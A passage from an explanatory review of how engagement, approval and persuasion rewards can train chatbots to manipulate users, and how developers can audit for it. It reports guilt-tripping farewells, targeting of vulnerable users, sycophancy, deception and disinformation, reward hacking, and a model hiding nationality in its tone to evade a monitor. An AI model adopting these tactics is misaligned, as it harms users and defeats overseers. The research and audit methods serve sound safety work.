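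The example overstates the gain, because many people leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the most engaged conversations. The guilt-inducing reply lengthens the average conversation by 6%, to 21.3 turns, if only a fifth of leavers say goodbye, and by 18% if half do.

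If the reward also counts turns in return visits, making users feel guilty could lower it. Suppose users come back after each conversation with a probability of 0.8. They then have five conversations on average, which at 20 turns each makes 100 turns. If guilt lengthens conversations to 28.6 turns but lowers the probability of returning to 0.7, users average 3.3 conversations and 95 turns.

De Freitas and colleagues tested real versions of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly plainer in this second experiment.

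| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
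| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the conversation. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The plea "I exist solely for you" is closest to the reply in the worked example. It did the least to keep people talking and made them much more inclined to quit the app. A system trained on both conversation length and return visits would probably drop it and keep the curiosity hook, which kept people talking longest with no measurable downside. Participants still rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after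 fifteen. Appeals to guilt might benefit more from a long relationship, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Rewarding the chance that the user stays

Some researchers now train directly on the user's willingness to continue. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, a group at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, call their method AT-GRPO. They used 3.4 million conversations between players of an online game and its AI characters to build a simulated user. Before each message, this user writes a marker that means either "continue" or "terminate". The model's probability P of writing "terminate" determines the reward for the agent's latest reply:

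p = min(2αP, 1)

r = 1 − p

If P is 0.10 and α is 1, the reward is 0.80. The researchers raise α from 1 to 1.2 over 100 training steps. By the end, the same reply earns 0.76, so the agent has to keep improving.

AT-GRPO also gives a reply credit for what follows. It explores several continuations and combines the immediate reward with the average reward at the ends of these branches:

r′ = 0.3 · r + 0.7 · (average later reward)

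With a limit of ten exchanges, the method looks about five exchanges ahead at the start of a conversation and only one ahead near the end. Suppose one reply earns 0.9 at once but leads to an average of 0.7 afterwards, while another earns 0.6 and leads to 0.9. The first scores 0.76 and the second 0.81, so training favours the reply that leads to higher rewards later.

In an example from the paper, a user wishes that the world would blow up. A character trained with ordinary GRPO jokes about it, while one trained with AT-GRPO asks what happened. For the first three exchanges, the AT-GRPO character has the higher risk of losing the user. When that risk reaches 0.63, the character changes the subject to ways of slacking off at work, and the risk falls to 0.33 and then 0.17. The GRPO character claims to have written down the user's office address, can't produce it and loses the user. The AT-GRPO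 character seems to change tactics when interest fades, which is the skill a good supporter needs, but this is a single conversation that the researchers chose.

Training with AT-GRPO lengthened conversations with simulated users from 3.91 to 5.23 exchanges. When five experts chatted with the systems without knowing which was which, the reward produced slightly longer conversations, lasting 4.95 exchanges with AT-GRPO and 4.53 with a version that had only learned from recorded conversations. But the experts rated AT-GRPO no more engaging, at 2.77 out of 4 compared with 2.79.

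This doesn't show that AT-GRPO manipulates users. In training, the conversation ends as soon as the simulated user decides to leave, so the agent can't practise responding to that decision. It can only act on earlier signs of boredom. Peng and colleagues also recognise that agents may prolong conversations by forcing users to stay or asking pointless questions. However, they asked people to rate fluency, consistency, diversity and engagingness, and these ratings would not show whether users stayed because they wanted to or because leaving was awkward.

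### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues show most clearly that a reward for approval can produce manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies good or bad. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a simple method for learning from such ratings, as a stand-in for stronger reinforcement learning.

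| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip, with a broken booking tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
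| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model behaved well in most of these settings before training, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar effects.

In the therapy setting, they also tried a more realistic mix of users. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested gullibility or overdependence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so other cues were enough to identify them.

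Such targeting is hard to notice, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 40% of gameable users approve of honest advice, while 10% and 90%, respectively, approve of harmful encouragement.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 79.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for gameable users only | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by only one percentage point, yet it is the best policy under this reward. In the actual experiment, a model trained with a user population that was 2% gameable scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Targeting and good timing both require a policy that responds to differences between users, so a test that only checks whether a system responds to the user would count targeted manipulation as a success.

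The experiment shows that rewards for engagement can lead to manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. All the users were simulated, and the researchers made them reward harm. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would react this way, which seems plausible. Their attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results.

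Simulated users may also exaggerate how welcome flattery and closeness are. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flattered the AI and sought a relationship with it more than human users did. In conversations with humans, the AI flattered more than the user did, but simulation reversed this. A companion app trained with such users may learn that emotional closeness is nearly always welcome.

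### Approval from real users

Meta has tested an approval reward on real people. Han and colleagues based the reward on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers trained a model to predict which messages would. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

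| Weight on hearts | Change in love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also began to end conversations for no reason. Once, it answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice to chat. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, even when nobody was leaving.

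Saying goodbye too early is a clear failure of timing, though not manipulation. A farewell works well after the user has got what they wanted, so it is a sign of success, but the reward encouraged farewells as if they caused success. The choice of reward matters a lot here, because a reward for length would have discouraged the same farewells.

Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than most. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the reward caused the changes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where flattery may do the most harm. The study did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

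OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is better known, but its cause is less clear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made its responses noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. They validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

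The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings in particular probably made the problem worse, because they can favour more agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

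Users' approval was also part of the reason OpenAI released the model with this problem. Users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' ratings. If a reward and a test both rely on approval, the test can't reveal that the system has learned to win approval in a harmful way.

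Ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or values or lead them to act against their values. Of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms. This suggests that a system trained on thumbs-up ratings alone would learn to produce more such conversations, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude to do so.

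### Rewards for agreement

An early example of learned deception comes from negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide up books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items and was rewarded with the total value of those it got. Some agents asked for an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up later as if making a concession. This tactic takes preparation, because asking for the worthless item brings no benefit until the agent trades it for something else. Nobody had programmed the tactic, but the agents had first learned from human negotiations, so they may have picked up part of it from people.

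*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how rewarding persuasion affects accuracy. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. For one experiment, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

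With two open models, this selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. The selection was not reinforcement learning, because the reward model only chose among replies and never changed the language model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning with the same reward would favour the same kinds of replies, and could strengthen the effect by making the language model write them more often.

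The false claims were probably a side effect. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion may therefore lead to falsehoods simply because it encourages models to make many claims and doesn't penalize errors.

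Rewards from simulated audiences can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled. Deception and disinformation increased even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

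### Companion apps and delusional conversations

Commercial companion apps already use the kind of reply in the goodbye example. De Freitas and colleagues held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each one, they exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, said goodbye and recorded the reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
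| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no paid extras at the time, so the pattern is consistent with commercial incentives mattering. But the six apps also differ in many other ways, including their characters and audiences.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer conversations, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose conversations showed signs of delusion. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. In the three messages after a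 user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too.

A chatbot rewarded for longer conversations could learn to return such affection. But romance may not have prolonged these conversations, since someone already deeply attached to a chatbot is likely both to write romantic messages and to keep talking. The study also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without coming to harm.

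Neither the app study nor the chat logs show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues observed how the apps behaved but did not examine how companies had trained them. A clingy reply could come from a character's written instructions, or from fiction and role-play in the training data. Moore and colleagues also studied chatbots' messages without examining their training.

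Sycophancy can also appear before preference training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at each stage of training. Models that had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

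In one of the models, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, not users' approval. A chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't show that its developer rewarded engagement. The finding doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues or Han and colleagues, because none of the stages that Yang and colleagues examined rewarded a model for its users' reactions.

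### When engagement and persuasion serve the user

People often keep using a system because it helps them. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. These figures adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may be more inclined both to give hearts and to come back. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

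Companies also have a reason to avoid obvious manipulation, because the clingiest replies made people want to quit the app. That incentive protects users only from tactics they notice and resent, and the curiosity hook caused no such reaction.

Users who approve of a conversation that seems harmful may also be expressing a real preference. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may want to hand over some decisions, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be glad of the help. But some users who sent such messages later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". If users give a thumbs-up before sending the message, the rating can't reflect any later regret.

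Persuasion can be in the user's interest too, as when an operator persuades a resident to leave before a wildfire arrives. It can also work without tricks. Of the eight approaches that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Across all their experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. A system that made as many claims but checked them first might be almost as persuasive, though a reward for agreement gives it no incentive to check.

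Sometimes it is right to delay a goodbye. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts and then signs off, a good supporter would ask whether they are safe before letting them go. Like the curiosity hook, this question comes as the user is leaving and prolongs the conversation. If both prolong it equally, a reward based on length is the same for both, even though only the safety question gives the user a reason to stay that they would probably accept afterwards.

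## Detecting and limiting manipulation during training

The reward alone can't show whether a system is learning to help users or to manipulate them, so a developer has to check separately. The system's own reasoning is unreliable evidence. When Williams and colleagues had a manipulative model think privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Auditing the replies themselves is safer, and doing so throughout training leaves time to change the reward.

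### Defining the forbidden tactics

Developers first need to write down, before training starts, which tactics the system must not use. Each definition should describe the reply, because readers can't see intentions. For example, anyone can search a transcript for replies that tell users their friends don't care about them, whereas "exploits loneliness" leaves too much to interpretation. It also helps to record the acceptable reply that looks most similar to each prohibited one.

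| Moment | Forbidden | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Goodbye | Expressing hurt that the user is leaving | Asking whether the user is safe, if they have mentioned suicide |
| Hesitation over a decision | Inventing a deadline | Mentioning a real deadline |
| Distress | Claiming that only the system understands the user | Listening, and asking who else could help |
| A question about risks | Leaving out a serious risk | A short answer that includes it |

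*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 manipulative tactics that could serve as a first draft of the list. False urgency, for instance, covers groundless panic about time limits or scarcity. A few entries, such as pretending to share the user's goals, depend on hidden intentions and would need rewriting. No list will be complete, so someone should also read the best-rewarded conversations without using one.

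### Measuring each checkpoint

The developer saves the model at regular intervals and runs every saved version, or checkpoint, through the same test conversations. The comparison should include the model from before training, which may already flatter users. The checkpoint with the highest reward needs the closest look because developers would normally release it.

Test conversations should resemble those used in training. Williams and colleagues often found no change on public tests for flattery and toxicity, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. Tests based on training situations reveal more, but usually only the developer has those situations.

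A model judge will have to label most of the replies, and its errors matter a great deal when a tactic is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of guilt-inducing replies and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If 1% of replies are guilt-inducing, the judge flags 5.75% of all replies. If the true rate triples to 3%, it flags 7.25%, so a tripling looks like a modest rise. The tester can correct for this by having people label a random sample, which gives both error rates:

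true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second case this gives (7.25 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 3%. The error rates can drift during training, because a model may learn the kinds of manipulation that the judge misses, so people also need to label samples from later checkpoints.

### Rates by moment and by type of user

If a companion app guilt-trips users every time they say goodbye, and goodbyes make up 5% of turns, its average rate of guilt-tripping is only 5%, even though its rate at goodbyes is 100%. The audit therefore needs to measure the rate of each tactic separately for each kind of moment and each type of user.

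Testing how a system handles rare combinations, such as a vulnerable user saying goodbye, takes some planning. If none of 300 replies is manipulative, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies). But if 2% of users are vulnerable and a fifth of conversations contain a goodbye, a tester would need 75,000 ordinary conversations to collect 300 goodbyes from vulnerable users. Writing 300 conversations that stop just before the goodbye takes much less work. Some full-length conversations are still necessary, because a short test can't catch a system that spends ten turns preparing the user.

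To check for targeting, a tester can give the model two versions of the same user that differ only in a few described traits. Williams and colleagues described one user as dependent and easily convinced and the other as independent. A large gap between the rates of manipulation for the two versions shows that the model's manipulation depends on those traits.

A system's role also affects how it responds to information about the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine models' replies with and without a description of the user. The description generally made the models more emotionally validating. It also made them more willing to challenge how the user saw the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. In a ten-round version with one model,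 rebuttals full of personal details led it to abandon its position more often than generic ones did. A system that remembers its users should therefore go through the audit with its memory on, in the role it will play once deployed.

Measuring ten tactics at four moments with three types of user gives 120 rates per checkpoint. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about six will seem to have risen when nothing has changed, so evaluators should repeat the test with new conversations when a result is alarming.

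### Comparing the reward with the user's interests

The final part of the audit can catch tactics that nobody thought to list. It compares the reward at each checkpoint with a measure of the user's interests that is not used in training. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure falls, the system has probably found a way to earn reward by acting against the user's interests.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports this divergence in a model trained as a counsellor. The reward came from a second model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. This reward rose throughout training, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate test that covers whole counselling conversations, climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, so choosing a version by reward alone would have meant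 keeping the worse one.

A good independent measure is harder to find for persuasion or companionship. One candidate is Kelley and Riedl's GoalPref-Bench, which has 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, a user wants to avoid injury but also wants extreme workouts. Because the scenario states the goal, the judge doesn't have to guess what would be good for the user. However, one language model wrote the scenarios and another judges the answers, and real people's goals are rarely so clear. Following up with users is slower but more convincing. Researchers could ask donors whether they stand by their donation, and ask the companion app's users a month later whether they still think it was good for them.

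### CogManip: manipulation with a hidden goal

Developers can start with two recent multi-turn benchmarks instead of building every test themselves. CogManip contains 1,000 scenarios in five areas: emotional support, decisions near the edge of the rules, civic issues, purchases and life planning. In each four-turn conversation, GPT-4o plays a user with particular weaknesses. The model under test writes private thoughts and a visible reply at each turn, and a GPT-4o judge reads both. The judge scores each of 15 manipulation tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

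Of the 13 models that Yue and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. All four scored significantly higher than each of the other nine, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Excessive flattery and two forms of hidden steering were the most common tactics. In 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied facts that the user had described.

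The tactics also varied by turn. Vague redefinitions and agreement with the user's mistakes were most common early, invented facts and faked authority in the middle, and dependence and emotional blackmail towards the end. Yue and colleagues interpret this as a staged process, and it may be, but a fixed schedule of tactics would produce the same averages.

The high scores may show only that a model follows instructions, because the test prompts it to manipulate. The prompt contains a hidden target, a list of the user's weaknesses and a question about how the model plans to reach the target. In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for creating dependence fell by 1.41 points when the prompt included an instruction to respect the user's autonomy, and rose by 0.70 when the prompt pushed the model harder towards an outcome. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned from training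 should remove the hidden target from the prompt before comparing checkpoints.

The judge's instructions also make it quick to find manipulation: they say that a single extra sentence of empathy can count and that zeros should not be given lightly. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After rescaling to remove differences in strictness, their scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. This shows that the judge's scores carry some real information, but they are not reliable enough to assess a single conversation or a small change between checkpoints. Yue and colleagues consider the correlation strong support for the judge.

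CogManip also measures how well the simulated user resists, and resistance was much lower where manipulation scores were high (a correlation of −0.89). This is weak evidence that the tactics would work on people, because the same judge assigns both scores and the simulated user is told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targets a weakness.

### CoMPASS: a user who grows attached

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by having the user pressure the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four people, such as a recently widowed retiree, who starts with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 turns, this person treats the chatbot as human, becomes attached to it, depends on it for decisions, or does all three. In a control version, the same person does none of these. Judges score each of the chatbot's replies on seven signals, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3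 (actively encourages the behaviour). The table shows each model's average scores over 100 conversations.

| Model | Accepts being treated as human | Encourages attachment | Encourages dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
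| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Older Grok fast model | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, which suggests that training choices matter more than scale. The benchmark can't show which choices matter, since the companies' models differ in many ways. Both benchmarks cover models available in spring 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

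The control version is a strength because it separates a warm manner from a reaction to the user's attachment. However, the measured size of that reaction depends heavily on the judge. The scores in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4, which gave 52% of replies a zero. GPT-5.2 gave a zero to only 9% of the same replies. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, so bias towards other Claude models probably doesn't explain the ranking. But their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between pressure and control, and in seven of those, pressure raised the score under one judge and lowered it under the other. Singh and colleagues had no human raters to show which judge was more accurate. An audit would therefore need to choose its judge in advance and use it for every checkpoint.

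CoMPASS tests how a model responds to a user who is already pushing for closeness, so a companion app that initiates closeness itself could still do well on it. Its twelve-turn conversations may also be too short. In a single trial run of 36 turns, the older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved".

### Adding safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce manipulation by also training on good behaviour. They mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. Harmful replies in the therapy setting hardly declined, but the models did better on public safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

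The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried versions of this filter with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the travel-booking setting, filtering backfired. It stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. This also earned approval, and the filter often missed it. Users would eventually have discovered the false booking, but they might never have realised that the model had steered them away from the trip.

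In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that remained. This makes sense if users approve more of a reply the further it goes towards harmful behaviour. The replies closest to the filter's limit would then earn the most approval of those that pass, so training would keep pushing the model towards that limit. Nothing stops the model from going past the limit once the filter is removed.

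### Giving user signals less weight

A system gains from a manipulative reply whenever

weight on approval × gain in approval > loss in the other rewards

If a reply raises the approval score by 0.5 and lowers the rest of the reward by only 0.02, any approval weight above 0.04 increases the total reward. Lowering the weight therefore discourages manipulation only when it makes replies less helpful in ways that the other rewards penalise.

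In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues saw the chatbot repeat farewells turn after turn when hearts had a weight of 0.3, but not at 0.1. The safety score, however, fell by about the same amount at both weights. For future work, they suggest counting hearts only for responses that already score high on helpfulness. That should prevent pointless farewells, but a flattering reply can score high on both hearts and helpfulness.

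### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues update the reward while training is running. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies along with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list, and the reward becomes:

r = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

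The method drops a penalty when the sampled replies no longer trigger it. Over 200 steps, this prevented most of the decline in the counselling test.

| Counselling score on MindEval | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged this test, which could have favoured the method. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the final scores were 3.54 and 4.06, a slightly larger gap.

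Training on whole conversations did not solve the problem without penalties. Baldo and colleagues tried it because a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect repetition across replies, and about 60% of replies had eventually begun with "Okay". They let the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, scored each with the earlier replies in view, and rewarded the average score. The reward again kept rising while the MindEval score rose and then fell, and several of the same habits reappeared, including asking several questions at once. With the penalties, the MindEval score stayed high.

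Retraining the reward model didn't prevent the decline either. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the known bad habits, but the counsellor developed new ones that exploited the reward model. This is a good reason to monitor training throughout instead of fixing the reward once.

The habits in this study were mostly stylistic, so it is only indirect evidence about manipulation. Targeted tactics would also be harder to find, because each check samples replies to 16 prompts and requires evidence from at least two. If 2% of prompts come from vulnerable users, only about one check in 25 will include two such prompts. Deliberately sampling the moments and users that the audit covers would help.

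### Rewarding what users endorse later

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (*Position*, 2026) attributes much of the problem to people choosing the better reply within a single session. This favours agreement and smooth conversation, and developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes. The penalty for a change of mind in the donation task is a simple attempt to account for later outcomes.

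*RLHS* (2025) describes a more general method, in which raters judge advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Compared with training on immediate ratings, this led to lower satisfaction at the time but higher ratings in hindsight, more real benefit and less regret. It should also make a false booking less rewarding. However, the method depends on the simulation being accurate, because one that wrongly showed users doing well after being flattered would reward flattery.

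Manipulation can also produce the user's later endorsement, a problem that better simulation can't fix. For example, a companion app might persuade someone to give up their friends, and a month later that person may be grateful to the app. The audit therefore needs some evidence beyond the user's opinion, such as whether they still see other people.

### Shortening the horizon

Another approach removes the incentive to prepare users in the first place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to maximise only the reward for its current action plus an overseer's approval:

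immediate reward + approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Rewards from later turns don't count, so the system earns no extra reward by setting up a trick the overseer wouldn't approve of.

In one test of MONA, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality was useful for the decision in the data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than a Welsh applicant's although the figures were identical. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

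The protection disappeared and the hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval. This is their objection to hindsight ratings. *RLHS* argues instead that ratings based on foresight cause systems to exploit the reward. Both can be right about different failures, because hindsight exposes a lie told in a single reply but can also reward a plan that spans several replies and ends with a satisfied user.

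MONA does not address manipulation that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery or making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025 because it may reduce performance and they considered those systems' potential for harm limited.

### Can a short horizon still teach timing?

Honest preparation and manipulative preparation both cost something now and pay off later. Take the companion app's remark that the user's friends never listen, which lowers approval by 0.10 at once and raises it by 0.05 on every later turn. If training counts M later turns without a discount, the remark changes the return by:

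−0.10 + 0.05 × M

Training favours the manipulative remark once M, the number of later turns counted, reaches 3. Now suppose a volunteer's request succeeds 20% of the time if made at once and 60% of the time after three turns of listening, with no improvement before the third. Training then favours listening only if M is at least 3, so in this example a model trained with enough later turns to learn patience also learns to make the manipulative remark.

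An overseer could separate the two by rewarding listening and penalising the remark, but the system would then learn the overseer's idea of good timing. If the overseer believes two turns of listening are enough and people need three, training won't correct the mistake, because the overseer's approval can't depend on how users later respond. Farquhar and colleagues accept more generally that their method won't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

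An intermediate horizon may avoid both cheating and poor performance, but the evidence comes from a toy problem. In a grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues found that very long horizons led to cheating, while very short ones led to failure if the approval was inaccurate. Even with quite inaccurate approval, some intermediate horizon produced good performance without cheating. In a coding task, training with MONA earned less of the measured reward than ordinary training but produced programs that worked better, so a short horizon doesn't always reduce real performance.

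Approval from a learned model has worked less well so far. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained a model to supply the approval in the same grid world. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath used 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so the agent may not have had time to learn either the task or the cheat.

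None of these experiments involves a user whose mind can change, so it remains untested whether a conversational system can learn good timing without learning to prepare users for manipulation. One plausible approach is to use randomised trials to find out when a change of tactic helps people, and then have the overseer approve changes at those moments. The system would learn the timing from people, which fits MONA's requirement that the overseer understand the plan but limits the system to timing that people have already worked out.

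### Legal requirements

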